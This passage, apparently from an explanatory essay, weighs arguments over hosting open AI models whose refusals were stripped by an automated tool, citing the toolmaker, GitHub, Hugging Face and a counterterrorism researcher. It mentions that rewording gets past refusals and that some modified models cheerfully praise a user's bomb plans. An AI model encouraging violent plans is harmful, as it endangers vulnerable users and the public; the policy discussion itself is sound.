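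Many requests that models refuse don't depend on rare knowledge. A model needs only ordinary writing skill to produce a phishing email or encourage someone's violent fantasy. Filtering could make refusals less important for biological weapons, but it would do little about these uses.

### The dispute over restricting derivatives

The developer of the automated refusal-removal tool makes the strongest political argument against limits. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI may say, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He also compares models to search engines, which criminals can use as well as everyone else. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* argues more broadly that open-source software is a public good that anyone can study and modify. GitHub and Hugging Face have a commercial interest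 in this position, though Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* concedes that openness comes with less control over risk.

There are also practical arguments against banning derivatives. Police can use a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers have to examine malicious code. Users can often get past a refusal by rewording the request, so a ban might inconvenience novelists and researchers without stopping many criminals. The toolmaker is preparing to keep his software available if hubs remove the models it produces.

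Supporters of limits reply that removing refusals changes more than access to information. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the counterterrorism centre that held the demonstration for the House, told NPR that some modified models respond with cheerful praise to a user's plan to build a bomb. He worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. A search engine doesn't praise a user's plans, so it is a weaker comparison for chat models than the toolmaker suggests. Evidence of harm is still mostly anecdotal, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives.

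The balance between harm and legitimate use differs greatly between kinds of derivatives, though both sides tend to argue about derivatives in general. An image model trained to undress one actress has an identifiable victim and hardly any legitimate use, so the case for removing it is strong even if copies survive elsewhere. A general language model without refusals has many legitimate uses, and its added danger depends on what information it can provide and what its user could have found anyway. For such models, unranking is easier to justify than removal. A researcher with a link could still download the file, while people browsing for a small or recent model would be less likely to accidentally choose one without refusals.
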